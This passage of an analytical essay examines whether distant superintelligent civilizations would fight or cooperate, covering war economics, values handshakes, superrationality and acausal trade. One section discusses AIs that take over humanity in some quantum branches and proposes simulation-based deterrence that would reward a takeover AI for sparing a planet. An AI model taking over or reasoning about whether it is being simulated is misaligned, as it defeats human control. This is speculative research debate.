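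Suppose the A-singleton spends 30 of its 100 units on an attack, and success would give it B's region with 80 units left, ignoring retaliation. With diminishing returns, A loses about 1.6 units of value by spending on the attack and gains about 8.9 if it wins, so attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 18%. With linear returns, the chance has to be above 37.5%. If B can destroy all but 10 units before it loses control, the threshold rises to 52% with diminishing returns, and attacking can't be worthwhile with linear returns.

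Readers have raised several doubts about Millidge's argument. An attacker might hide its fleet, brake with something less visible than a rocket, or simply send more projectiles than any defence can handle. A civilization with a billion-year head start might control so much more energy that it wouldn't need to use it efficiently. The analysis also assumes that today's physics will still describe the limits of engineering after a billion years of progress. I trust the geometric part of the argument most, which is that targets can scatter and information about them gets old. The economic part depends on the two sides being roughly equal.

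Sandberg's talk lists near-equal technology and flat borders among the things that would prevent war. Two civilizations that set out at the same time and speed meet along a flat surface. If one set out much earlier, it wraps around the other, leaving the surrounded civilization in a weak bargaining position. The talk also concludes that mutually assured destruction doesn't work at large enough scales. That seems plausible, because a civilization spread over many galaxies can survive any single retaliation, which might take millions of years to arrive. Hidden second-strike weapons would therefore increase such an attacker's losses but couldn't wipe it out.

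### Hobbes in space

In 2018, the philosopher Phil Torres expected space to be much more violent. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that people without a common government fight over resources, out of fear, and for reputation, and that only a "Leviathan", a power strong enough to enforce peace, can end the fighting. Torres argues that nobody could build a Leviathan across the stars, so settling space would risk catastrophic war, and we should delay it as long as possible.

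Torres gives three reasons why a Leviathan would fail. Isolated colonies would evolve, or redesign themselves, into new species with different emotions and ways of thinking. Signals would travel too slowly for the colonies to share institutions. And future weapons might be too destructive and long-range for deterrence to work. Some political scientists think that democracies rarely fight each other, or that trade keeps the peace, but space colonies might not be democratic or trade with one another.

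The law scholar John Danaher, who reconstructs the argument in that post, replies that isolation should reduce conflict, because colonies that share no resources, rarely communicate and live 200 light years apart have little to fight about. He also argues that a merely possible chain of events is not a good enough reason to give up space settlement. His first reply is persuasive about resources but less so about fear, since a colony might worry about a neighbour's weapons even if it wants nothing from them.

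On Fearon's account, the absence of a government explains why nothing stops a war, but not why two sides would choose one when a deal is better for both. Torres's reasons can partly explain that choice. Slow signals and unfamiliar minds create private information, and powerful weapons might give an advantage to whoever strikes first. But if defenders have the advantage, as Sandberg and Millidge argue, striking first gains little, and most of the pressure that Torres describes disappears. Whether two singletons would fight therefore depends more on whether weapons favor attack or defense than on the absence of a government.

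### One actor and a whole galaxy

Another argument for pessimism applies even if no one can win a war. If some technology lets a single actor destroy a galaxy, one use of it is enough. The novelist Charlie Stross gave the example of a civilization that releases one machine programmed to copy itself and attack any planet with signs of technology. Physicists have also speculated about vacuum decay, in which empty space falls into a more stable state. The change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path without warning.

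The worry is cumulative. If *N* independent star systems each have a probability *q* per year of causing such a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it for *T* years is approximately

e^(−*N* × *q* × *T*).

If each of a billion systems has a one in a billion billion chance per year of destroying the galaxy, the galaxy has a 37% chance of lasting a billion years. Its chance of lasting ten billion years is less than one in 20,000.

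This calculation assumes that the systems are independent and that their risk stays the same. If they all run the same decision-maker, they might all reliably refrain, and more systems would add little risk. The calculation also assumes that such a catastrophe is possible. Nobody knows whether our vacuum can decay, and if it can't, that part of the risk is zero however long the galaxy lasts. Self-replicating machines are clearly possible in principle, but monitoring across the galaxy might catch them.

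Sandberg calls even vacuum decay "only a local problem", because the expansion of the universe would stop it from reaching everywhere. But a bubble that started today could spread through the whole affectable universe, including any neighbour close enough to exchange signals.

So a singleton can't treat peaceful neighbours as harmless. If a neighbour lets its colonies do whatever they like, the singleton might be safer if the two agreed to inspect each other. The same technology would also make war even less attractive, since a desperate loser could use it.

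### Values handshakes

Scott Alexander, on his blog Slate Star Codex, describes a deal that goes beyond dividing territory. Suppose one superintelligence aims to turn the universe into paperclips and another into thumbtacks, and both know that the first would win a war with 60% probability. In a values handshake, each replaces its own program with a successor they both agree on, which pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

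A shared successor and a treaty that gives each side half the universe both avoid the risk and waste of war, including the risk that the winner ends up too weak to resist a third party. But a successor can also put each resource to its best use without negotiating every exchange, and it presents a united front to outsiders.

The outcome of a "60–40 mix" depends on how the deal defines it. Under the most obvious definition, the successor maximizes 0.6 × A + 0.4 × B. With linear values, it would spend every unit on A, because a unit of A always counts for more. B would refuse this deal, since it would get nothing, while war would be worth 64 to it. With the square roots of the running example, the same formula gives A 69% of each region and B 31%, and both sides do better than they would alone, with about 16.6 for A and 11.1 for B. To get an actual 60–40 split with linear values, the deal has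 to specify shares of resources or a bargaining rule, such as a weighted version of the Nash bargaining solution.

Alexander's handshake requires the two sides to trust each other and agree on the odds. Agreeing on the odds runs into Fearon's problem again, since each side can get a larger share by bluffing about its strength. Trust may be harder to establish. A superintelligence could show the other its source code, but it might be running different code, and a more capable superintelligence could produce a better forgery. It also might not have a separate list of goals to show, because the values of a system that learned from experience may be spread throughout it, as human values are.

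Building the successor together avoids part of this problem. Neither side has to prove what it wants if both can examine the new agent's design and watch each other build it. They could then hand over their resources to it in small steps, so the first to cheat would gain only one step's worth. Each side would still need to know that the other was handing over everything.

Distance makes negotiation harder, because two capitals in neighbouring galaxies could exchange only 200 messages in a billion years. Colonies at the border can negotiate much faster, but this helps only if they can commit the rest of their civilizations to the agreement. They might be able to if every colony runs an identical copy of one decision-maker, since the copy at the border can work out what the others would accept. If the copies have drifted apart, the agreement commits only the border colonies.

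Inspection also conflicts with defence. Billions of habitats on random orbits are hard to attack because nobody can find them, but for the same reason inspectors cannot count them.

But the deal doesn't always need perfect inspection. Suppose A and B agree to share both regions evenly, and B secretly keeps 20 of its 100 units. A then gets a value of about 13.4 instead of 14.1, well above the 10 it would get alone. B would have to hide more than 82 units before the deal left A worse off. If values are linear and neither has a better use for the other's material, hiding even one unit leaves A worse off than if the two had never merged.

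## How decisions can be linked without contact

Two singletons that never meet can't inspect each other or hand over resources step by step, as they could if they met. Each has to act alone and will never find out what the other did.

Agents that cannot contact each other might still cooperate in two ways. The first is superrationality, which Douglas Hofstadter named in 1983. If two agents reason alike, each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. This requires no knowledge of any particular partner, and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) applies it to the whole multiverse. The second is acausal trade, in which each agent builds a model of the other and helps it only if it predicts from the model that the other would help in return. The agents can be very different, but each needs detailed knowledge of the other.

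### Hofstadter's donation game

Oesterheld explains superrationality with a game adapted from Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter. Anyone who answers C gives each of the other 19 players $2, and anyone who answers D gets $5. They play once, can't communicate, and care only about their own money. The letter adds that Hofstadter chose them because they think alike about problems like this one.

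If everyone answers C, each player gets 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone answers D, each gets $5. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by answering D.

A superrational player knows that the others have the same letter and think the way she does, so they will probably reach the same answer she does. She can therefore mostly ignore the outcome in which she defects and the other 19 cooperate. That leaves $38 if everyone cooperates or $5 if everyone defects, so she answers C. Hofstadter compared this to schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. Each child works out the answer rather than choosing it, so a child who gets 39 can expect the others to get 39 as well.

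The likeness doesn't have to be perfect. If answering C raises each other player's chance of answering C by *d*, it raises the amount she expects to receive by $38 × *d*, which is more than $5 if *d* is above about 13%. With 2,000 players, *d* only has to be above about 0.13%.

In the multiverse, answering C means promoting other agents' values when this takes little away from your own. Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering, in a world where little suffering is left. She can produce either 1 more unit of value by her own standards or 100 units for agents who care about things like art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art lives in a fascinating world full of suffering that she could relieve with little effort. If the two make decisions in the same way, each has a reason to promote the other's values.

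Oesterheld thinks that distant agents who would do the opposite of whatever we do are rare, because no evolutionary pressure favors them. Three or more agents also cannot all be opposites of one another. If one agent always does the opposite of a second, and the second always does the opposite of a third, the first and third always match. In a large group, the average correlation between two agents' decisions can therefore be strongly positive but only very slightly negative.

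### Helping someone who can't help back

Superrational cooperation, unlike ordinary trade, doesn't require the agent you help to be the one who helps you. In Oesterheld's donation circle, six people each choose between keeping $2 and giving $5 to the next person. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. But if they think alike, someone who gives can expect the person before her to give too, so she expects $5 instead of $2.

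With repeated play, ordinary self-interest could also sustain cooperation in the circle, but each person's response would have to pass through all the others, and one careless player could end the cooperation. Superrational cooperation only requires each player to resemble the one before her, so it works equally well in a circle of any size.

Cooperation through linked decisions works even when help goes only one way. In the donation ladder, each player can help only those further down a long list, so the players she helps can't help her in return. A player who doesn't know her position almost certainly has someone above her, and that person probably reasons as she does.

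So a rich singleton can have a reason to help the values of a poor one that could never repay it. Its reward comes from other singletons, some of them perhaps richer still, that make the same kind of choice. Nor does anyone have to find their own benefactor. Suppose *n* perfectly linked agents each give *b* units of value to *k* others picked at random. Each agent expects to receive

*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b* = *kb*,

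and prefers this policy if *kb* is more than it could produce for itself.

An agent can't make an exception for itself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He chooses it because it would suit him best, but the same kind of reasoning would lead a player called Dana to exempt Dana. Likewise, a singleton that helps only those who can repay it should expect similar singletons to do the same, and so should expect no help from the ones it could never repay.

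### Why knowledge can break the link

Suppose you are about to post your decision to cooperate when the postal worker tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. He has watched these games for years and is almost always right. You now learn almost nothing more about the others' choices from your own, so you get $5 more by defecting. The other players hear similar predictions and reason the same way, which is why the predictions come true. If he had told everyone that all the others would cooperate, they would still have had a reason to defect.

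The donation ladder has the same weakness if players know their positions. The first player has nobody above her, so she gains nothing by giving and defects. The second player works this out and defects too, as does each player after her.

Oesterheld's remedy is updatelessness, following the policy you would have committed to before receiving the information. In his example, a reliable predictor flips a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, you get $10,000, but only if the predictor thinks you would have paid on tails. Before the flip, committing to pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After tails, paying only loses you $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. In the donation game, updateless players cooperate whatever the postal worker says, so he has no reason to predict that they will defect.

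### The break-even ratio

In the running example, an A-singleton that splits its 100 units evenly between A and B produces 7.07 units of each and gives up 2.93 units of A. Suppose that splitting raises the chance that each other A-singleton splits by *a*, and the chance that each B-singleton splits by *b*. It expects about 500 others of each type. Each extra A-singleton that splits costs it another 2.93 units of A, while each extra B-singleton that splits brings it 7.07. The expected change is

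500 × 7.07 × *b* − 500 × 2.93 × *a* − 2.93.

The last term, the singleton's own sacrifice, is negligible in a large world, so splitting pays if 7.07*b* is greater than 2.93*a*, or in other words if

*b*/*a* > 0.41.

If links *a* and *b* are both 10%, splitting gains about 204 units. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 3%, splitting loses about 43 units. A larger population doesn't change the ratio.

Smaller concessions can pay at much lower ratios. The first few units spent on B produce a lot of B, and the last few spent on A produce little A. In this table, the links are the chances that others make a concession of the same size:

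| Units each singleton gives to the other type's values | A lost per A-singleton | A gained per B-singleton | Break-even *b*/*a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 1.34 | 5 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 7.07 | 0.41 |

With linear returns, small concessions have no such advantage. If every unit of resources yields one unit of value, an A-singleton loses as much per unit as it can gain from a B-singleton, so *b* would have to be greater than *a*. If half of each region's material is twice as good for making A and the other half twice as good for making B, as in an earlier example, the threshold is 0.5.

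A greater variety of values also lowers the threshold. Suppose there are 100 equally common sets of values and every singleton spends one unit on each. An A-singleton then produces 1 unit of A instead of 10, but gets 1 unit from each cooperator in the 99 other groups. The threshold is 9/99, or about 0.09, if all the groups are large and everyone knows what the others value.

A toy calculation illustrates the ratio with a million agents, only 1% of whom share your values. Each agent can take $1 for its own values or create $3 that is divided equally among everyone's values. If you choose one option, each agent who shares your values is 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose it too, and every other agent is 0.1 points more likely.

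If you take the dollar, your values get that dollar plus 9,999 × 0.002 × $1 from like-minded agents, or about $21 in total. If you share, $0.03 of your $3 goes to your own values. Like-minded agents add 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03, or about $0.60, and the others add 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03 = $29.70. The total is about $30, so sharing is better.

The result depends on the ratio of the two links, which is 0.5 here, with break-even at about 0.34. If your link to everyone else were half as strong, sharing would bring only about $15, and taking the dollar would be better. Taking the dollar would also be better if both links were a hundred times weaker, because your own dollar would no longer be negligible. It would bring $1.20, compared with $0.33 for sharing. If there were a hundred times as many agents as well, sharing would be better again.

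### Are agents linked mainly to their own kind?

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the running example, this means that *b* is much smaller than *a*. He thinks this reason for doubt applies at least to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences too.

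This could happen if agents use their values when they decide whether to cooperate. An A-singleton might consider general arguments about decision theory, but also how much A it would get, how easily it can produce B, and how likely others are to want A. Other A-singletons consider much the same things, while B-singletons ask different questions and might reach different answers. If general arguments determine the decision in one case out of ten, and A-specific considerations in the other nine, *b* might be about a tenth of *a*.

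Oesterheld had answered an earlier version of this worry, that we are linked only to near-copies of ourselves, by arguing that a decision theory is compatible with almost any values. Two agents can both use evidential decision theory even if one wants happiness and the other wants paperclips. Other supporters of ECL add that advanced reasoners should become more alike, either because there is one correct way to reason or because effective methods displace weaker ones. An agent could also think of its choice more generally, without reference to A or B, as whether to help others when it would give up little by doing so.

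These replies make it plausible that *b* is greater than zero. But they don't show that it is 41% of *a*, and nobody can measure either number. Describing the choice in general terms helps only partly, because each agent's own values may still influence whether it adopts the general policy.

If *a* is 10% and *b* is 1%, the A-singleton loses about 114 units by splitting evenly and gains about 2.4 by giving away a single unit. On an expected total of 5,010, that gain would hardly guide anyone's actions. With returns this steep, DiGiovanni's objection shrinks cooperation to almost nothing without eliminating it. With linear returns, even that gain disappears.

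### The causal objection

For a causal decision theorist, *a* and *b* are irrelevant even if they are large, because splitting doesn't cause any distant singleton to do anything. Philosophers usually debate this using Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theorists take both boxes because the contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box because people who do so usually find $1 million in it.

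David Lewis complained that evidential decision theory is an irrational policy of "managing the news". On this view, an A-singleton that splits its resources is only arranging to receive good news about the B-singletons. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) question this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They point out that you only want to consider worlds in which you perform an act when working out how good it would be, and the evidential theorist uses the probabilities that hold in those worlds.

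Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld, who rejects causal decision theory, cites a survey of philosophers in which about 30% would take both boxes and 20% would take one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both.

Critics also say that reasoning from correlations leads to superstition. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to chew gum and to develop fatal throat abscesses, while chewing gum helps protect against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Everyone should chew gum, but an evidential theorist might refuse because chewing would be a sign of having the gene.

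Oesterheld answers that the gene physically affects both the choice and the disease, whereas superrationality relies on a logical link, since two agents with the same decision procedure give the same answer. Also, someone who decides by thinking about the study learns little about her genes from her choice, because her reasoning already explains it. Similarly, wet grass is no evidence of rain if you know that a sprinkler watered the lawn. As with the copies, this answer is less convincing for civilizations that are merely similar.

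The philosopher Arif Ahmed has a counterexample to causal decision theory. You must choose between two bets on *P*, the proposition that the past causes you to take the second bet. The first bet wins $10 if *P* is true and loses $1 if it is false. The second wins $1 if *P* is true and loses $10 if it is false. The first bet leaves you $9 better off than the second whether or not *P* is true, and you can't control the past, so causal decision theory seems to recommend the first. But anyone who takes the first bet loses $1, because *P* is then false, while anyone who takes the second wins $1. Some defenders of causal decision theory question whether this is a genuine decision.

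Even a causal decision theorist would sometimes commit in advance to cooperating. If you will play the donation game tomorrow against copies that someone makes of you tonight, a commitment today causes the copies to cooperate. Oesterheld notes that this reasoning applies to quantum branches that haven't split yet, but not to civilizations that already exist elsewhere. A singleton could therefore commit its future branches to helping one another. It would gain little unless the branches' values later diverged, since agents with the same values have little to trade.

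### Beliefs that support themselves

The break-even calculation treats *a* and *b* as given, but if agents know they are in this situation, *a* and *b* depend partly on what everyone believes about them. An A-singleton shares if it thinks its sharing is evidence that others will share, and whether it is evidence depends on whether the others reason the same way.

Treutlein describes linked decisions with dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. A dependency equilibrium is a set of beliefs about how everyone's actions are correlated, under which nobody expects to do better by taking a different action. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, a player's expectations about what the others will do may depend on its own action.

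Many different beliefs pass this test. Treutlein shows that any arrangement that leaves every type at least as well off as purely selfish behaviour is a dependency equilibrium. Each participant only has to believe that if they follow the arrangement, the others will too, and that if they don't, the others will act selfishly.

In the running example, this even includes every singleton giving 99 of its 100 units to the other type's values. Each A-singleton would then produce 1 unit of A, and each B-singleton about 9.95. The expected total of A would be about 5,476, more than the 5,010 from selfish behaviour. If an A-singleton believes that keeping more than 1 unit means that everyone else will keep everything, it should give away 99. But it could just as well believe that everyone will give away 50, or 10.

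So the result shows that cooperation is consistent with evidential reasoning, but not that anyone should expect it. Purely selfish behaviour is also a dependency equilibrium, and in a game with additive values it is essentially the only one if the agents' choices are independent. Evidence that their choices are linked has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how minds work.

An agent can't link its decision to those of others just by deciding to. Oesterheld compares this to committing to output the hundredth digit of π and then answering 6 in order to make the digit 6. If the agent answers 6 regardless, its answer was never linked to π. Similarly, a singleton that has committed to share no matter what gets no evidence about others from sharing. Its earlier decision to commit could still be evidence that others made the same commitment.

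### Trade by simulation

In acausal trade, a singleton gets evidence about its partner's behaviour by modelling the partner. An A-singleton would first estimate which other kinds of singleton exist and choose a kind, such as B, whose values it can serve using few resources. It would then simulate a typical B-singleton, or study how such an agent must reason, to see whether B's behaviour depends on what B predicts about A. If B would help regardless, or would never help, A has no reason to help. If B helps only when it predicts that A will help, A should help. B goes through the same steps to decide whether to help A.

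A's simulation of B contains a simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on without end. Each agent can avoid this by cooperating outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulating the other and copying its answer. The chain then ends after 20 steps on average. Because it always ends with someone cooperating, both agents cooperate. Against a partner that always defects, an agent following this rule cooperates only 5% of the time.

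The question-and-answer post *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* points out that traders of this kind usually want to verify that their partner cooperates, which nobody needs to do in ECL. It also suggests that "commitment races" don't make much sense in ECL. In such a race, each side hurries to commit to a tough demand before it has modelled the other, so that the other has to give way. An agent in ECL that rushed to make a tough demand would have evidence that similar agents were doing the same.

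In the best-known account of simulation-based trade, Scott Alexander imagines superintelligences in separate universes simulating one another and agreeing to merge their values. *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) argues that this is impossible whether or not the simulations are perfect. According to Heinen, a perfect simulation would itself be a real universe, and since real universes can't communicate, the AI running the simulation couldn't learn anything from it. An imperfect simulation, he argues, would drift away from the original, and nobody could detect the error.

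The argument about perfect simulations seems to confuse two senses of "real universe". Distant universes can't communicate with us because no signal can travel between them and us. A simulation runs on a computer in our own universe, so we can read its output however exact the simulation is. Heinen makes a better point, that what the AI learns would change its behaviour, so it would no longer match the simulation of it running elsewhere. This is the problem of endless nesting again, which agents can avoid by predicting each other's policies instead of copying each other's entire histories.

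Trade can be worthwhile without perfect prediction, although his argument about imperfect simulations assumes otherwise. Suppose an A-singleton and a B-singleton are considering an even split, and B splits whenever it predicts that A will. If B's predictions are right with probability *q*, then by splitting, A gives up 2.93 and raises its expected gain from B by 7.07 × (2*q* − 1). The trade is worthwhile for A if *q* is above about 71%. B only has to predict this one decision, not track every event in A's universe.

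Heinen also observes that a simple mind can't simulate a more complex one, so all the traders would have to stay below some common level of complexity, and they couldn't agree on that level without already trading. This is an obstacle for unequal partners. A weaker singleton might still prove something about how a stronger one behaves without simulating it, but it would have to know a lot about the stronger one's design.

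### Payment across quantum branches

Agents in different quantum branches might make better trading partners, because their branches share a history. The case people discuss most is a trade between civilizations that survive the invention of advanced AI in some branches and AIs that take over in others. The survivors could spend some of their resources on what such an AI values, on the condition that AIs of that kind leave a planet for the people they defeat. People disagree about how much the survivors could give any particular AI.

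Skeptics argue that each AI's share shrinks exponentially with the survivors' uncertainty about which AI to reward. With *N* bits of uncertainty, the survivors have to divide their resources among 2ᴺ candidates. With 10 bits, each gets about a thousandth, and with 40 bits about a trillionth. Branches where people know exactly which AI took over are of little use, because by the time people have that AI's code, they have probably lost to it too. Skeptics compare the survivors' task to reconstructing the past of a gas that has spread through a room. It is easy to describe plausible positions for the molecules, but extremely hard to pick out the arrangements that really came from a compressed gas in one corner.

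Defenders reply that the survivors don't have to identify anyone. They could simulate many AIs that seem to be taking over a planet, and reward those that spare it. Suppose AIs take over in half of all branches, and the survivors in each of the other branches run two such simulations. A new AI that can't tell whether its world is real should assign a two-thirds probability to being in a simulation. If sparing one planet would get it ten planets in the simulators' universe, it should spare the planet.

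The skeptics answer that the simulators have to guess among a huge number of possible AIs, so any particular AI is very unlikely to appear in their simulations and should conclude that it is almost certainly real. Defenders respond that any particular AI was equally unlikely to arise in reality, so the two improbabilities cancel. One defender offered to bet $100 that neutral judges would agree with him, and a skeptic was willing to bet the same amount against him.

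Each side is partly right. Suppose AIs that take over come in 1,000 equally common kinds, and the survivors know which kinds they are. The survivors must divide their budget by 1,000, but each kind also controls only a thousandth of the lost branches, so the payment per branch doesn't fall. If the survivors can't distinguish these from 999,000 other kinds that never occur, 99.9% of the budget is wasted, and the payment per branch falls by a factor of 1,000. The payment per branch therefore depends on the gap between what physics determines and what the survivors know, not on their total uncertainty. The skeptics think this gap is enormous. The defenders doubt that a young AI could know the true distribution better than an advanced civilization could, though they concede that this would be a serious problem for the plan.

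### Whether singletons are better placed than humans

Singletons have clear advantages over humans as acausal traders. Humans can't simulate a superintelligence, and a distant trader has little reason to help people if it can't predict their decisions or if they might not carry them out. A singleton controls its whole domain and might be able to commit itself to a policy.

In work on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), Oesterheld expects our smarter descendants to be better than us at working out how to benefit distant agents, and recommends making sure that they cooperate superrationally. They could also do more for those agents. Humans face a trade-off because the distant agents most like us have limited power and probably similar values, while those who could help us most, such as superintelligences, probably reason least like us. A singleton's closest counterparts, by contrast,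 may be other singletons that control whole galaxies.

But if a singleton understands other minds well enough to predict what B-singletons will do, its own choice is no longer evidence about them, as in the case of the postal worker. It avoids this problem only if it became updateless before it learned too much. Humans know almost nothing about distant civilizations, so they haven't yet lost the link in this way.

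The order in which a civilization learns things therefore matters. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* raises the possibility of preventing early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. A system that studied distant agents before decision theory might discover that it should have made a commitment earlier, but by then it would have no reason to make it.

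More intelligence doesn't clearly resolve DiGiovanni's objection either. If advanced reasoners converge on the same method, *b* may rise towards *a*. But singletons that share values would also become more alike. If the final decision still depends on what each singleton wants, the ratio could stay below 0.41 however well they all reason.

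## How large the gains from cooperation are, and how uncertainty shrinks them

If the A-singletons and B-singletons are linked closely enough for cooperation to make sense, how much they gain depends on what they value and how they can produce it, and some of them gain nothing.

If values are linear and unrelated, splitting resources gains nothing by itself, just as when two singletons meet. When half of all singletons hold each of the two sets of values, A gets an average of 50 units per region whether everyone is selfish or everyone splits their 100 units evenly. Cooperation then helps only if it produces more total value from the same resources.

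### Where the gains come from

Singletons can gain more from cooperation when their values have diminishing returns. A singleton that wants to prevent suffering, or to preserve cultures and species, may achieve most of what is possible at home with a small part of its resources. Further resources would then do far more for its values in a region where nobody has pursued them yet than at home. This requires returns to diminish within each region but not across regions. A singleton that wants one perfect library to exist somewhere, for example, gains nothing from a second one in another universe.

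It is unclear how many singletons would have such values. A civilization that can rearrange matter as it likes might turn its last tonne into happy minds as easily as its first, whereas most things on Earth get harder to produce the more of them we make.

Cooperation can produce gains even if only one side has diminishing returns. In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Alice gets one unit of value for every unit that either of them spends on her. Bob gets √(2*x*) from each person who spends *x* units on him. If both are selfish, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16. In Treutlein's compromise, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob and the rest on Alice, so she gets 11.3 and he gets 3.85. Both gain because the last few units Bob spent on himself added little value for him, while each adds a full unit of value for Alice.

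If returns diminish smoothly, someone who was previously selfish loses almost nothing by making a small enough gift, which Robin Hanson calls "marginal charity". Singletons can keep gaining from cooperation as long as they face different exchange rates between A and B. If one singleton can produce 3 more units of B by giving up 1 unit of A, and another can produce 1 more unit of A by giving up 1 unit of B, together they can produce 2 more units of B without losing any A. Their total gain depends on how quickly those rates converge as they trade.

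Singletons with linear values can gain from cooperation if some goods serve both values at once. Suppose A is friendship and B is athletic achievement. A mind that wins a team championship with its closest friends might provide 0.75 units of each for every unit of resources. If everyone creates such minds, A gets 75 units per region instead of 50. Two singletons can't share a good if one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other wants as few as possible. If their values are identical, they have no reason to change what they make.

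The gains from cooperation can be very large if there is something that everybody values. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves or with something they all value, such as flourishing civilizations. Suppose each person gets 1,000 units of value from a galaxy of their own simulations and 1 unit from any galaxy of the shared good, whoever owns it. If everyone makes simulations of themselves, each person gets 1,000 units. If everyone makes the shared good, each gets a million. Each person's values are linear in the number of galaxies, and the gain comes entirely from the number of people who benefit from each galaxy.

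Reducing suffering may be a good of this kind. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* suggests that many more aliens may share our concern about suffering than our idea of a wonderful future, which could depend on accidents of human history. If ten times as many share that concern, but their decisions are linked to ours only half as strongly on average, reducing suffering becomes five times as valuable.

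Cooperation can also save resources that opponents would otherwise spend fighting each other. Finnveden imagines two factions, A and B, competing for influence on one planet, while factions with the same values compete on another. If a supporter of A stops competing and works on something both factions want, A loses some influence on the first planet. But supporters of B who reason the same way also stop competing on the other planet, so A gains influence there, and both factions get more of what they both want.

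### The square-root result

Treutlein calculates how the gain from diminishing returns depends on beliefs. His example uses square-root returns, as the running example does. Let *p* be the probability that an A-singleton assigns to any other singleton also holding A, and suppose B-singletons are equally confident about B. There are so many singletons that each can ignore what it produces for itself.

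If every singleton gives *x* of its 100 units to the other type's values, an A-singleton expects each of the others to contribute

*p* × √(100 − *x*) + (1 − *p*) × √*x*.

The first term is what the other singleton contributes if it holds A, and the second is what it contributes if it holds B. Without cooperation, *x* is zero and the expected contribution is 10*p*. To find the best *x*, set the value of giving one more unit equal to the value of keeping it. This happens when √*x* ÷ √(100 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, so

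*x* = 100 × (1 − *p*)² ÷ (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

With this *x*, the expected contribution is 10 × √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²), which is the same as 10 × √(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)). Dividing by the selfish 10*p* gives the relative gain:

√(1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ *p* − 1.

The two types are mirror images, so the same *x* is best for both and they have nothing to bargain over.

| Probability that another singleton shares one's values | Units each gives to the other type's values | Gain over selfish behaviour |
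|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 41% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 5.4% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6% |

With 1,001 singletons and *p* at 0.5, cooperation raises the A-singleton's expected total from 5,010 to about 7,078. In the earlier example, every singleton inferred from its own values that 82% of the others shared them. Each would then give only 4.6 units, and cooperation would raise the expected total from 8,210 to about 8,405, or by 2.4%.

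The gain is small in that case because both types believe they are in the majority. They can gain much more if they agree about which type is in the majority. Treutlein considers a case in which everyone, including the B-singletons, thinks that 75% of singletons hold A. In the running example, selfish behaviour then produces an average of 7.5 units of A and 2.5 of B per region. In his compromise, every singleton spends about 85 units on A and 15 on B, which produces 9.2 of A and 3.9 of B. A gains 23% and B gains 56%, compared with 5.4% each when both types think that 75% of the others are on their side.

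The gain grows with the number of different sets of values, provided that everyone knows what the others want. With *m* equally common sets, each singleton can spend 100/*m* units on each, and everyone gets √*m* times as much as under selfish behaviour. With 100 sets, everyone gets ten times as much, a gain of 900%. If the singletons can't distinguish the 100 real sets from 9,900 others that nobody holds, they do best by keeping about half their resources for their own values and spreading the rest over the other 9,999 sets, which reduces the gain to about 41%.

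### The double decrease

In the square-root case, the gain falls much faster than the chance of finding a partner. Between the last two rows of the table, the chance that another singleton holds the other values falls from 25% to 10%, a factor of 2.5, while the gain falls by a factor of almost 9. Treutlein credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who called it a "double decrease" because doubt makes each side give less and also discount what it expects to receive.

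Suppose there are only two agents, and each must give up *y*²/2 units of its own value to raise the other's by *y* units. If both certainly exist, each should raise the other's value by 1. Each then gives up ½ and receives 1, for a net gain of ½.

Now suppose each thinks there is only a probability *q* that the other exists. It should keep giving until the next unit of value for the other costs it *q* units, so it gives *q* units in total at a cost of *q*²/2. The other agent, if it exists, also gives *q*. The expected gain is therefore

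*q* × *q* − *q*²/2 = *q*²/2.

If *q* is ½, each agent gives half as much as before, and there is only a 50% chance that anyone is there to give in return, so the expected gain falls from ½ to ⅛. If the agents ignored this uncertainty and still gave 1 unit each, the expected gain would be zero.

In a smaller group, an agent's gain can fall merely in proportion to the number of partners. If an agent knows for certain that it has two partners instead of four, each with different values and costs as above, its gain falls from 2 to 1 because each partner still gives it as much as before. The gain falls faster only if the missing partners would have made the others' help more efficient, for example because some goods serve three or four values at once.

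Weak links between decisions shrink the gain in the same way as doubts about who exists, because Treutlein's formula can include both in the probabilities. If A and B are equally common, and an A-singleton's choice is linked to other A-singletons with strength *a* and to B-singletons with strength *b*, the gain over what the linked A-singletons would produce selfishly is √(1 + (*b*/*a*)²) − 1. This is 5.4% if *b* is a third of *a*, the same as when *p* is 0.75, and 0.5% if *b* is a tenth of *a*.

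### Logarithmic returns and Paretotopia

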